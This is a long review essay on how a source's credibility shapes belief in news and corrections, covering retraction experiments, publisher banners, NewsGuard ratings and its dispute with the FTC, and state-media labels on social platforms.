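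Two other features of the experiments seem more promising as explanations. People who learned about the source late had just been writing about what the accusation implied, which gave them a chance to settle on an interpretation. The attack on Rivett also mentioned her claims about the drug, so it presented the claims together with the reason to doubt them. Hey and colleagues suggest deliberately repeating the claim when revealing who made it, but they left that idea for future research. The success of reminders in ordinary corrections makes it plausible, but those reminders accompany a statement that the claim is false, which gives readers more information about the claim than a fact about its author does.

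### When readers distrust the retraction

Readers may also suspect the motives of whoever issues a retraction. In a 2010 study, Guillory and Geraci asked people why they thought somebody had issued a retraction. Most said it was to correct a mistake. A substantial minority thought it might be a cover-up, and those people relied more on the original claim.

Guillory and Geraci followed this up in 2013 with a story about a politician seen taking a bribe. A retraction worked better when it came from a credible source. When they varied trustworthiness and expertise separately, only trustworthiness made a difference. Pluviano and colleagues later reported the same pattern for misinformation about vaccines.

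Expertise probably does matter, and the bribery story was a poor test of it. The "experts" included the accused politician and his campaign manager, while one of the non-experts was the wife of his rival. The politician knew whether he had taken a bribe, but he was unlikely to admit it if he had.

Ecker and Antonio (2021) therefore tried again in *Can you believe it?*, using sources whose expertise came from training or work, such as a water department biologist in a story about pollution from a mine. In the first experiment, 53 students read six main stories. Five contained a short retraction, each from a different type of source.

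| Source of the retraction | Reliance on the claim (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.31 |
| Low trustworthiness, low expertise | 5.04 |
| Low trustworthiness, high expertise | 5.19 |
| High trustworthiness, low expertise | 4.37 |
| High trustworthiness, high expertise | 4.33 |
| Highest available on both | 4.55 |

Retractions from less trustworthy sources had essentially no effect, and expertise again made no difference. But students didn't trust even some of the "high trustworthiness" sources much, rating the non-experts in that group only 1.92 on a scale from 0 to 4. The highest-rated sources scored 3.02 but were no more effective, so avoiding obvious suspicion may matter more than earning a lot of trust.

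The second experiment, with 68 students, did not replicate the main result. Reliance on the claim was 3.13 among readers who had never seen it and 4.93 among those who saw it without a retraction. It was 5.24 after a retraction from a trustworthy source and 5.88 after one from an untrustworthy source, so neither retraction reduced reliance. The retraction from the untrustworthy source may even have strengthened belief in the claim, though the evidence for that is borderline. Ecker and Antonio suspect that asking participants to rate the credibility of every message as they read it made them unusually sceptical, mainly of the retractions.

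Disbelief in a retraction makes continued influence worse, but it isn't the only cause. In the same experiment, the 23 students who gave a trustworthy source's retraction the top credibility rating still had an average reliance score of 4.83, well above the 3.13 of readers who had never seen the claim. This is evidence against the simpler explanation, suggested by O'Rear and Radvansky, that continued influence might occur only in people who don't believe the retraction.

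*Vaccination against misinformation* likewise found that trustworthy retractors did no better than expert ones, and raises the possibility that participants weren't paying attention to who the sources were. A review by Walter and Tukachinsky found that the informant's credibility strongly affected continued influence but the retractor's had no significant effect. Hey and colleagues found effects of similar size for both, in an experiment that showed each source's description on its own screen, where readers could hardly miss it. The retractor's credibility may matter mainly when people notice it.

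### When expertise matters

Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, offer a convincing reason why expertise had seemed useless. The expert sources in earlier studies often had something to gain from the retraction. To separate expertise from trustworthiness, they rewrote the warehouse fire story for 226 people on Mechanical Turk. An investigator reports no evidence of combustible materials in the room. For some readers he has investigated hundreds of fires, and for others this is his first. Some readers also learn that he owns a lot of company stock, which would lose much of its value if the materials had been there.

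When Anderson had no stock in the company, readers found the experienced investigator's retraction about 0.8 points more believable on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for how honest he seemed. They also endorsed the original claim about 0.8 points less. When he owned stock, experience slightly reduced the retraction's believability. A second study, with 353 undergraduates, again found that expertise made the retraction more believable only if Anderson had nothing to gain. In that study, trustworthiness had a larger effect than expertise.

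This pattern fits Bovens and Hartmann's model, because readers learn nothing from a denial that Anderson would make whether or not it was true, however much he knows. The benefit was less clear when Susmann and Wegener counted how often people used the claim in their written answers. In the first study, the drop for a disinterested expert was too small to be reliable. People may accept that a claim is probably false and still use it to explain an explosion.

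Many of the people public institutions want to reach may distrust them. Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, studied this problem with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Participants read one of six misleading articles about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some read a warning about common misleading tactics before the article, and others read a rebuttal after it. Half of these messages named the European Commission as their source, and the rest named no source.

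Early warnings and rebuttals both roughly halved the odds that people would strongly agree with the false claim, and rebuttals did slightly better on two of the four measures. Naming the European Commission as the source made no overall difference. However, among people with little trust in the European Union, a rebuttal that named the Commission lowered the article's credibility less than an anonymous one did. Bruns and colleagues urge caution about this exception, partly because they measured trust after the experiment, when the messages could already have affected it.

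Despite this result, readers may care who corrects a claim. The study compared the Commission with an unnamed source, and people tend to treat unnamed sources as credible, so naming even a well-trusted institution could add little. The rebuttals also contained arguments that readers could judge without relying on the Commission's word, whereas Ecker and Antonio used bare denials.

The slight advantage of rebuttals in this study does not necessarily conflict with the advice to reveal sources early, because the early warnings described misleading tactics in general, not the article's author. Readers can use a fact about the author to interpret each sentence, but after a general warning they still have to recognise the tactic when it appears.

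### Source blindness

Readers can apply what they know about a source only if they notice who it is. Pearson called the failure to consider source information while processing news "source blindness". In a 2017 study by the Media Insight Project, only about two in ten people could remember the source of a news article they had read.

In *Processing Vaccine Misinformation*, Amazeen and Krishna (2023) showed 760 US adults a Facebook post with false information about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, from either a friend or a paying sponsor, together with a correction. The correction came from a doctor, a friend, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or an undisclosed source. They expected people to judge the source's motives, use those to judge its credibility, and then decide whether the false claim was accurate. They found this pattern only among people who correctly remembered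 where the misinformation came from.

People who remember a source may differ from those who don't in other ways, such as being more interested in vaccines, so the result doesn't prove that making everyone remember the source would make everyone use it. But some experiments suggest that the main obstacle is getting people to pay attention to the source. Van Boekel and colleagues found that a source's credibility affected how people processed refutations only when they were told to pay attention to it.

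A memory test gives the same result whether a reader never noticed a source or forgot it, but the two problems need different remedies. A later reminder may help a reader who forgot, but one who never noticed the source will have formed a picture of the event without it, like the late groups in the dead-fish experiment. Remembering a source is probably necessary for discounting it, but Hovland and Weiss's results suggest that it is not sufficient.

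### Witnesses and jurors

In court, jurors often hear reasons to doubt a witness only after the witness has testified, when the other side's lawyer begins cross-examination. If jurors responded like the readers who learned late about the bloggers, these attacks would have little effect. But the lawyer usually goes back over the testimony while attacking it, so jurors hear the claim and the reasons for doubt together. Jurors also know from the start that each side has called witnesses to support its case, so they have some reason to be on guard before anyone testifies.

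Retracted information seems to have less influence on sceptical people. As evidence, Ecker and Antonio cite work by Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson, who studied whether suspicion helps mock jurors disregard information, and later research by Schul, Mayo and Burnstein. A study of false reports about the 2003 invasion of Iraq found the same relationship outside the laboratory. But people can distrust the wrong message. When Ecker and Antonio asked students to judge the credibility of every message, the students apparently became suspicious of the retractions and kept using the retracted claims. A juror who distrusts everyone might similarly dismiss the evidence that discredits a witness.

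Witnesses can also pick up false information after an event, for instance from a leading question. Several studies have found that such details distort memory less when they come from a less credible source. But Wagner and Skowronski found evidence that credibility has only a limited role in the formation of false memories.

A juror who learns that a witness is unreliable can at least try to set the testimony aside, because they know which statements came from that witness. But someone who has absorbed a misleading detail into memory may no longer know that it came from another person. A warning that comes after the information may also fail when people do remember the source. In research on continued influence, Buczel and colleagues have argued that a warning given after a claim but before people make a judgement may come too late to change how they have understood the claim.

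## Ratings and labels on news outlets

Someone scrolling through Facebook may see only a small grey web address showing who published a headline. Platforms and rating companies have tried making the publisher's name more visible or adding a score for its reliability. Both approaches give readers the discounting cue together with the claim, which the dead-fish experiment suggests is a good time to give it. But two large studies found no effect on average.

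### Naming the publisher

Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, showed 24 political headlines, half true and half false, to 562 Americans. The headlines were laid out like Facebook posts. One group saw no publisher, another saw the publisher's web address in the usual grey text, and a third group also saw a large banner with the publisher's logo. All three groups were about equally good at telling the true headlines from the false ones. Showing the publisher also made no reliable difference to what people were willing to share, although that result was less clear.

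A replication with 1,845 people again found no difference between the banner and the grey text. The banner did not help supporters of either party, and it worked no better on people with a college degree.

This is surprising, because changing the name on a message usually changes how persuasive it is. Dias and colleagues thought readers might already guess from a headline what sort of outlet had published it. They asked 250 other people how much they trusted the publishers, and compared the answers with how accurate each headline had seemed when its publisher wasn't shown. The correlation was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a broader set of 600 headlines from 60 mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake-news outlets, it was 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another.

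In Bovens and Hartmann's model, learning that an outlet is untrustworthy should matter little if its headline is already hard to believe. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an unnamed publisher is reliable, and that an unreliable one would be as likely to print the headline as not. The reader then learns that the chance of the publisher being reliable is only 20%. If the headline had a 50% chance of being true to begin with, the reader's belief in it should fall from 75% to 60%. If it started with a 5% chance, belief should fall only from 14% to 7%.

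In a further experiment with 2,007 people, naming a distrusted publisher generally lowered the ratings of plausible headlines, and naming a trusted one generally raised the ratings of implausible headlines. Ratings hardly changed when a distrusted publisher was named for an implausible headline or a trusted one for a plausible headline. For both kinds of publisher, a headline's rating without a publisher had a correlation of about −0.4 with the change after naming one. Chance probably accounts for some of that correlation, because a headline that one group happened to rate highly would tend to get a lower rating from the next group anyway. But chance wouldn't explain why ratings fell for distrusted publishers and rose for trusted ones.

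Publisher names had the most effect on plausible headlines from distrusted outlets, which may not be a good thing. Dias and colleagues fact-checked the 120 such headlines in their collection and found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood. They could not settle the other 21. Doubting all of them would have meant doubting about two true headlines for every one that contained some falsehood. However, this count weights every headline equally, and a true headline can still sit above a misleading story.

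Labels that describe the type of story may also have little effect on how credible readers find it. In two online experiments reported in *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility*, Peacock, Masullo and Stroud (2022) found that readers paid such labels little attention and thought the stories no more or less credible because of them. A label that explained the type of story was easier to remember but no more influential.

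### Ratings in people's browsers

A publisher's name doesn't help readers who know nothing about the publisher, so NewsGuard, an American company, tries to inform them by rating news sites. Its journalists and editors score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. A browser extension shows a green shield beside sites that score at least 60 and a red one beside sites that score less. By 2020 the company had rated more than 5,000 sites, and over 41% of them were rated red.

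Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested the extension on members of a YouGov survey panel in the summer of 2020. They asked a random group to install it and compared that group with the other participants three to four weeks later. Both surveys were completed by 3,337 people, 968 of whom let the researchers see which websites they visited.

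The group with the ratings did not visit fewer unreliable sites or a larger number of reliable ones. All five measures of news diet changed by less than 0.08 standard deviations. Participants also judged six false claims and four true ones about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, and the ratings changed belief in them by less than 0.03. Trust in the media did not change.

The paper is inconsistent about how many people used the extension. It reports that 95% of those asked to install it passed a browser check, but also that 57% of those who finished the study installed it. If the lower figure is right, the average effect on actual users could be nearly twice the effect on the whole group, but would still be small.

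Most people had little chance to benefit from the ratings. More than 65% of those who shared their browsing had not visited a single unreliable site in the two to three weeks before the experiment, and the news sites they visited had an average score of 87.6. People also spent very little time on Google's results pages, where they might have seen several shields at once. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations confined to the other 35% would average 0.07 across the sample, which is below the minimum of about 0.09 that the study could reliably detect for browsing.

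The tenth of participants with the worst news diets showed some sign of an effect. The average score of the news they read rose by 5.4% during the experiment and by 8.6% in the two weeks afterwards. This group had fewer than 100 people, and Aslett and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. NewsGuard highlights these figures on its website, where it appears to describe the later period as two more weeks of access to its ratings. But by then the extension was no longer free, and its shields showed ratings only to people who had paid. If the later gain is real, people had learned something that lasted after the ratings disappeared.

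The study is good evidence of the effect of giving these ratings to a broad group of Americans, but much weaker evidence of the effect of a red shield on people who actually look at one.

### Low ratings for unfamiliar outlets

In *Combating Fake News on Social Media with Source Ratings*, Kim, Moravec and Dennis (2019) showed 590 American adults eight headlines about abortion, formatted as Facebook posts and attributed to invented outlets such as HotNews.com. The first two headlines had no rating, and the others had a rating of 1.1, 2.6 or 4.9 stars out of five.

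Some participants read that experts had produced the ratings, some that Facebook users had rated the outlets' articles, and some that users had rated the outlets directly. A second experiment, with 299 people, dropped the middle rating and mixed unrated headlines with rated ones.

| Who produced the rating | Low rating, first experiment | Low rating, second experiment | High rating, first experiment | High rating, second experiment |
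|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −0.78 | −0.37 | +0.18 | +0.03 |
| Users, rating articles | −0.60 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Users, rating outlets | −0.37 | −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.09 |

*Change in belief on a seven-point scale, compared with unrated headlines. The −0.08 and all the high-rating figures in the second experiment could easily be chance.*

A low expert rating lowered belief by nearly half a standard deviation in the first experiment and by about a quarter of one in the second. The advantage of trusted authors in older persuasion experiments was between these two effects, at 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations. High ratings had little effect, perhaps because people already give an unknown outlet the benefit of the doubt. The ratings had no consistent effect on liking or sharing beyond their effect on belief.

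Ratings may also make unrated headlines less believable. Unrated headlines scored 4.82 for believability in the first experiment, where people saw them before any ratings, and 4.42 in the second, where they were mixed in with rated ones. Kim and colleagues concluded that seeing some ratings had made people suspicious of outlets without them, even though people had been told that some outlets might not have a rating yet. They saw this suspicion as useful against short-lived fake-news sites, but it would also penalise honest new outlets.

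The comparison is weak because it is between two different groups of people. High-rated headlines also scored roughly half a point lower in the second experiment, which suspicion of unrated outlets wouldn't explain.

Kim and colleagues assigned the ratings to headlines at random. Their experiments therefore show that people discount claims from low-rated outlets, but can't show that ratings help people tell true claims from false ones.

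### Credibility scores in a simulated feed

In *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024) measured discernment among 415 Americans, who tried to gain followers on a simulated social media site. The participants saw 80 posts, half of them true, on subjects such as the national animal of Scotland. About half of the participants saw a credibility score from 0 to 100 on every account, including their own. A participant's score tended to fall after they liked or shared a false post and rise after they flagged one.

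Afterwards, everyone rated the claims again as plain text, with no account names or scores. Participants who had seen scores believed the false claims about 0.35 standard deviations less than the other participants did, and the true ones about 0.5 standard deviations more. Their discernment was about 0.5 standard deviations better. They also liked and shared fewer false posts, but engaged with true posts about as much as the others did.

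These results are impressive, but discounting probably explains little of them. The scores averaged 55 for accounts that posted true claims and 42 for accounts that posted false ones, but they overlapped so much that a reader who compared one of each and trusted the higher score would be right only about two times in three. The comments were better evidence, because other users accurately confirmed or rejected every claim there. Participants also had their own reputations to protect. Prike and colleagues suspect that the scores made people think harder about whether posts were true, and reading the comments was one way to find out.

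The scores were also for individual accounts, most with names like "DogPerson", so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a rating of a newspaper they already read.

### Why some labels worked

Kim and colleagues' participants had unusually good reasons to use the ratings. They had never heard of the outlets, the headlines were plausible enough that belief in them had room to fall, and an explanation of the ratings appeared just before the rated headlines. Prike and colleagues' participants would have found the scores hard to miss because their own scores kept changing.

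In the publisher-banner experiments, by contrast, readers could already infer from the headlines much of what the outlet's name would have told them. Some people may also have ignored the banner, but inattention can't explain all of Dias and colleagues' null results, because in their later experiment the publisher's name changed ratings when it conflicted with the impression the headline gave. Inattention and lack of exposure are more convincing explanations for the NewsGuard result, since many participants may rarely have seen a red shield.

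A label helps readers judge a claim only if it is a better guide to whether the claim is true than their own impression. NewsGuard rates a site's general practices, and a site with poor practices can still publish plausible headlines that are mostly true. Its ratings may therefore be more useful for deciding which sites to read than for judging a single headline from a low-rated site.

### Political loyalty

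Readers may also trust a source because it shares their politics. In an experiment published in 2017, Swire and colleagues showed people true and false statements that Donald Trump had made while campaigning for the Republican nomination. Republicans who supported Trump believed the statements more when they were attributed to him, and Democrats believed them less. In 2022, Traberg and van der Linden reported a similar pattern for news outlets. People judged misinformation more reliable when it came from outlets whose politics they shared, apparently because they found those outlets more credible.

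Shared politics may not be enough to bias readers. In *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, Traberg, Harjani and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 20,477 people and found that similarity to a source biased readers only when the source was highly credible. Dias and colleagues' only Fox News headline is a small exception to the general pattern of partisan effects. The Fox banner had no effect, even though Trump supporters strongly trusted Fox and Hillary Clinton's supporters strongly distrusted it. One true headline is too little evidence to conclude much from.

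Researchers disagree about what causes partisan source effects. One explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people want a claim to be true or false and treat the evidence accordingly, for instance by looking harder for flaws in unwelcome news. The other is that people trust different sources and update their beliefs accordingly, which can drive those beliefs apart even when everyone follows Bayes' rule. Both explanations predict what Swire and colleagues found. Even without motivated reasoning, a Republican who considered Trump well informed should have believed him more, and a Democrat who considered him dishonest should have believed him less.

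Trump's supporters also became less inclined to believe his false statements after reading corrections, but did not change how they intended to vote. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of motivated reasoning, in which people defend their side's claims against all evidence. It fits ordinary updating, since a voter can accept that a candidate was wrong about one fact and still prefer that candidate's policies. The finding by Traberg and colleagues also fits updating slightly better, because pure loyalty should make readers more inclined to believe an outlet on their own side even when its reputation is poor.

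Kim and colleagues provide better evidence for motivated reasoning. Their participants believed headlines more when they suited their views on abortion, and *Says Who?* (Kim and Dennis, 2019) reported the same tendency. Some of this may be reasonable, because people who disagree about an issue often also hold different beliefs about the facts. But one headline was about the Girl Scouts planning a fundraiser for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, and a person's opinion of abortion has little obvious bearing on whether that is true.

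The effect of how well a headline suits someone's views may be smaller than Kim and colleagues suggest. They describe it as comparable to the effect of a low rating, which is roughly true of their first experiment. But participants in that experiment gave their opinion of each headline's subject while looking at the headline and its rating, so one answer could have influenced the other. In the second experiment, participants were asked about abortion separately, and a shift of one standard deviation in how well a headline suited their views changed belief by 0.15 points, compared with 0.37 for a low expert rating.

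A better test would measure how much people trust each source on subjects where they have no stake, then check whether they trust it more on political claims. Even this would miss any bias in how people came to trust the source.

If partisans disagree mainly because they trust sources to different degrees, a rating from someone they respect should change their minds. If they mainly defend what they want to believe, they may decide that the rater is biased.

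### Ratings by the public

One response to suspicion of expert raters is to ask the public to rate outlets instead. In 2019, Pennycook and Rand had nearly 2,000 Americans rate how much they trusted 60 news outlets. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted these outlets more than hyperpartisan or fake-news sites. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Dias and colleagues found the same ranking of the three types of outlet in two more samples.

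The crowd's ratings were accurate partly because people distrusted outlets they did not know. The ratings became much less accurate when Pennycook and Rand left out people who were unfamiliar with the outlet. Distrusting unfamiliar outlets works because most of the bad sites were obscure, but it might also give a good local newspaper a low rating.

Readers may also give such ratings little weight. In both of Kim and colleagues' experiments, low ratings had the least effect when users had rated the outlets directly, the method Pennycook and Rand found accurate. User ratings of individual articles influenced readers about as much as expert ratings did. Readers seemed to regard both kinds of user rating as more emotional than expert ratings. A platform could avoid this problem by using the public's ratings to decide how prominently to show an outlet's articles, instead of displaying the ratings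 to readers.

### NewsGuard and the US government

By late 2026, the main legal dispute over NewsGuard was about advertisers, who use its ratings to avoid paying for space on unreliable sites. In a petition to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, NewsGuard (2026) cited the insurer Geico, which it said had unintentionally become the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a Russian government site.

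Critics see this service as a way to deprive conservative outlets of money. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC when it began investigating NewsGuard, wrote in November 2024 that the company "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC demanded extensive records of the company's ratings, methods and communications in May 2025. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then in January 2026 asked the agency to withdraw the demand, arguing that its criteria were apolitical and that the FTC was punishing it for protected speech.

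The 2020 examples from Aslett and colleagues don't suggest that the ratings simply follow an outlet's politics. Fox News had a green shield, while the left-wing Daily Kos and the right-wing Gateway Pundit both had red ones. But a few examples can't show whether the ratings are fair on average.

NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026. The court docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NEWSGUARD TECHNOLOGIES v. FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION* shows that it also challenged a condition the agency placed on the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. NewsGuard contends that the condition effectively bars Omnicom from using its ratings. According to Foretek (2026), in *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*, the FTC replied that NewsGuard had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks and could not show that the investigation was retaliatory.

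On 15 April the FTC (2026) announced that it and a group of states had acted "to stop collusion between the nation's largest advertising agencies". Under the resulting settlement, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis may not direct clients' spending based on views about the accuracy of news reporting or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless a client explicitly asks. The FTC then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying the settlement had made them unnecessary.

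R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* welcomed the withdrawal and noted that a court had blocked a similar FTC demand to the campaign group Media Matters after finding a retaliatory motive. NewsGuard, however, told the court that the settlement had widened the harm by extending the Omnicom restriction to three more agencies. The judge refused a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. By early October, a panel of appeal judges had questioned its lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal still appears to be undecided.

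The settlement does not stop readers from using the browser extension. But a rating company that loses advertising agencies as customers has less money to check websites, so the restrictions could eventually reduce the number of outlets with ratings.

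## Foreign influence campaigns: labelled, disguised and exposed sources

Some of the unreliable news sites that advertisers try to avoid belong to governments. Russia funds the television network RT, formerly Russia Today, and China funds the broadcaster CGTN. Both publish for foreign audiences. YouTube began labelling channels like these in 2018, and Facebook and Twitter followed in 2020. The labels name the government behind an outlet but, unlike NewsGuard's scores, don't rate its accuracy, so readers have to decide what government backing implies about the news.

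Labelling a foreign government's news can help only if people discount it once they know its source. Fisher (2020), in *Demonizing the enemy*, found that Americans did not. They read an RT article accusing Ukraine's government of human rights violations, and Fisher varied whether they knew that it came from RT and what the network was trying to achieve. The article lowered opinions of Ukraine either way.

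Those readers did not necessarily trust RT. A hostile outlet can report real abuses, and even a source trusted at 0.2 should raise belief a little in Bovens and Hartmann's model. But such a source should raise belief less than an unnamed source that readers assume to be ordinary. Either naming RT did not make these readers much more suspicious, or they did not apply their suspicion to the article.

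### Labels that people miss

In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, Nassetta and Gross (2020) twice tested YouTube's label, "RT is funded in whole or in part by the Russian government", on Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants watched either a video about birdwatching or an RT video with or without the label.

In April 2020 the label was a pale grey box below the video. Only 38% of the people who could see it said they had noticed a label, and they were no more likely than other viewers to know who funded RT. YouTube then made the box blue. In the second experiment, in July, 51% noticed it, and the share who knew that the state funded RT was ten percentage points higher than among viewers without a label. Nassetta and Gross also made a version that showed the same words inside the video frame for ten seconds before and after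 the clip. Of the people shown this version, 64% knew about the funding, compared with 51% for YouTube's own label.

The RT video in the July experiment claimed that elite news organisations were inventing stories about Russian interference in the 2020 election. Without a label, it lowered trust in mainstream news by 5% compared with the birdwatching video. With YouTube's label, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. When the label appeared inside the video frame, there was no detectable drop.

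These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Each compares RT viewers with birdwatching viewers, and a drop can be reliable in one group and just short of reliable in another even if it is almost the same size in both. The people who saw YouTube's own label also watched on YouTube, with other videos suggested at the side, while the others watched inside the survey.

In *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025) copied the tag that Twitter used in 2022, a line of small grey text under the account's name. They showed 2,555 Americans 16 tweets, one at a time. Six were attributed to *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Only 12.6% of participants said they had heard of it, about the same as for an outlet the researchers had made up. Some participants saw it tagged as Chinese state media, some as Serbian, and some as state media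 with no country named. Another group saw no state-media tags, but saw a blue false-information label under each false tweet.

| What readers saw | Belief in false *Global Times* tweets (1 to 4) | Correctly recalled the kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| No tag or label | 1.92 | – |
| "China state-affiliated media" | 1.99 | 14.6% |
| "Serbia state-affiliated media" | 1.98 | 31.3% |
| "State-affiliated media" | 1.92 | 25.2% |
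| Fact-check label | 1.73 | 52.1% |

The tags did not measurably reduce belief, which averaged 1.96 across the three kinds of tag. The sample was large enough to narrow the plausible effect to between a fall of 0.03 points and a rise of 0.09, while the fact-check label lowered belief by 0.19. The tags also had no measurable effect on belief in true tweets or on trust in *Global Times*.

Betzer and colleagues think most people never noticed the tags. The recall figures support this, and may overstate how many people noticed them, because 11% of those who saw no tags also said they had seen a state-media tag. People were generally paying attention, since when shown a list, 84% could pick out a tweet they had read.

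The false tweets, like some of the headlines in the publisher-banner experiments, were hard to believe to begin with. But the fact-check label still reduced belief in them, so belief had room to fall.

That label did not lower trust in *Global Times*, although Westbrook and colleagues had found that corrections make people think worse of the source. The difference may be because half of the *Global Times* tweets were true and carried no warning, and other outlets' false tweets had the same label.

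### What readers think of the government named

A label that people notice may still fail, because its effect depends on what they think of the country behind the outlet. Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski (2024), in *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, ran two experiments on Facebook's "state-controlled media" label and also studied real engagement before and after Facebook introduced it. Labels reduced engagement only when people noticed them and had a negative view of the country. Training helped more people notice the labels. The label might increase engagement if people like the country, as with Canada. Betzer and colleagues cite work by Tao and Horiuchi in which tags did not change the perceived accuracy of posts from authoritarian countries' state media but made posts from democracies' state media seem more accurate.

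Labels should help readers decide how much to discount a source, and one that identifies an unfamiliar outlet as Canadian public media gives many readers a reason to trust it more. But a label can mislead readers whose trust is misplaced. A third of Betzer and colleagues' participants said they had at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media. Among them, the Chinese and Serbian tags appeared to raise belief in the false tweets by about 0.12 points. This analysis was unplanned, and it is a little odd that a tag so few people recalled would have any effect. But some of these participants may have taken "state-affiliated" to mean official, and therefore reliable. A label that explained how much control the government has over the outlet might prevent that mistake.

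*Foreign Anti-Mainstream Propaganda and Democratic Publics* (Mader, Marinov and Schoen, 2022) reports eight experiments on which people the Kremlin's messages persuade, conducted within a survey of 2,303 voters in Germany. On a range of foreign and domestic issues, people read either a pro-Kremlin account that attacked the political mainstream or the account usually given by Western politicians and independent media. The researchers named the source for some readers but not for others.

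The Kremlin's account changed the views only of people who mistrusted the government, believed in conspiracy theories or paid little attention to politics. The effects were small, and naming the Russian source was not generally an effective defence. There was some evidence that foreigners find it harder to change opinions on domestic issues, where people may feel that outsiders should not interfere.

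People who think their own government lies to them have less reason to treat a rival government as the worse source. Labels may therefore mean least to the people most open to this kind of message. A trial by the research organisation RAND also found that a label's effect depends on the audience. *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* (2020) reports that naming the source of real Russian propaganda made some Americans less willing to "like" it, but only in certain groups, which the researchers had defined by people's news habits.

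### Twitter before and after the labels

Liang, Zhu and Li (2023), in *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing*, measured what people actually shared rather than what they said they would share. They analysed 49,126 tweets by 30 Chinese media accounts from before and after Twitter labelled the accounts. People shared the accounts' tweets less as soon as the labels appeared, and the decline lasted, particularly for political content.

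Twitter dropped the labels in April 2023. In *X's Unchecked Propaganda*, a report for NewsGuard, Sadeghi, Brewster and Wang (2023) counted likes and reposts for 12 Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets in the 90 days before and after the change. The total rose by 70%, from 2.93 million to 4.98 million, although the outlets posted about as often as before. RT's count nearly doubled, while *Global Times*'s rose by 26%.

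Sharing fell when the labels were added and rose when they were removed. This pattern is consistent with the labels having worked, but it could also reflect other changes at the time. To isolate the labels' effect, researchers would need to know how much people would have shared the same posts in the same weeks without them.

Twitter made another large change on both occasions. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Tech platforms struggle to label state-controlled media* (2020) reports that when Twitter announced the labels, it also said it would stop recommending the labelled accounts. In 2023 it ended that restriction as well (Fortune, 2023). Fewer people share a post if fewer people see it, whatever they think of its author. This second change could explain both the drop in 2020 and the rise in 2023, so the two don't confirm each other.

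Twitter made the two changes in 2023 on different days, which helps a little to separate their effects. DFRLab, which investigates online influence campaigns, tracked accounts run by RT, CGTN and Iran's PressTV in *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023). Several of the accounts had been losing followers for months and suddenly began gaining them around 29 March. DFRLab concluded that Twitter had probably started recommending them by then. The labels stayed until about 20 April, so the accounts began to grow while readers could still see who was behind them.

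Those dates also affect NewsGuard's comparison. Its "before" period ran from 21 January to 20 April, so Twitter was probably already recommending the accounts for roughly the last 23 of the 90 days. This would make the increase look smaller than the full effect of the two changes together, but it doesn't help separate their effects. Sadeghi and colleagues mention recommendations as a possible cause. They also mention X's paid subscriptions, which promote subscribers' posts and which nine of the 12 outlets appeared to have. News events could have contributed too. One of PressTV's most popular posts was a meme mocking President Macron's response to protests in France.

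Twitter's restriction on recommendations probably mattered more than the grey tags, because few of Betzer and colleagues' participants noticed the tags, even when they saw tweets one at a time. Two details support a role for the labels. Liang and colleagues found a larger drop for political posts, although the restriction covered whole accounts. Twitter had also put a more visible warning, with an orange exclamation mark, on posts that linked to state media, and Betzer and colleagues did not test it. Neither detail is decisive, since Twitter may have been recommending the political posts most before 2020.

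Facebook's figures have a similar problem, because the company began blocking state outlets' advertisements to people in the United States on 17 June 2020, the same month that it introduced its labels (Gleicher, 2020, *Labeling State-Controlled Media On Facebook*). Moravec and colleagues' experiments are therefore better evidence than their before-and-after data.

*Look Who's Watching* (2021) examines reactions to labels by analysing 8,071 comments posted before and after YouTube labelled five state-funded channels, including RT, Al Jazeera English and Voice of America. The effect depended on what the audience already preferred. People who seek out a channel often do so for its point of view, and may already know who funds it.

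Platforms also have to label the right posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked Facebook posts containing Russian state media's material about Ukraine and reported that 91% had no label (Ahmed (2022), in *Facebook Failing to Label Posts Containing Russian Propaganda About Ukraine*). Twitter made the opposite mistake in April 2023, when it labelled the American broadcaster NPR as state-affiliated. NPR is editorially independent, and Twitter's 2020 policy had specifically exempted it. Giving NPR the same label as RT makes the label less informative to readers.

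### Hiding the source

A government that expects people to discount its news can try to hide the source. Sometimes changing an outlet's name is enough. Russia Today became RT in 2009, and one of its subsidiaries, In The Now, looks like any other producer of short news videos. The name *Global Times* could belong to a newspaper from any country.

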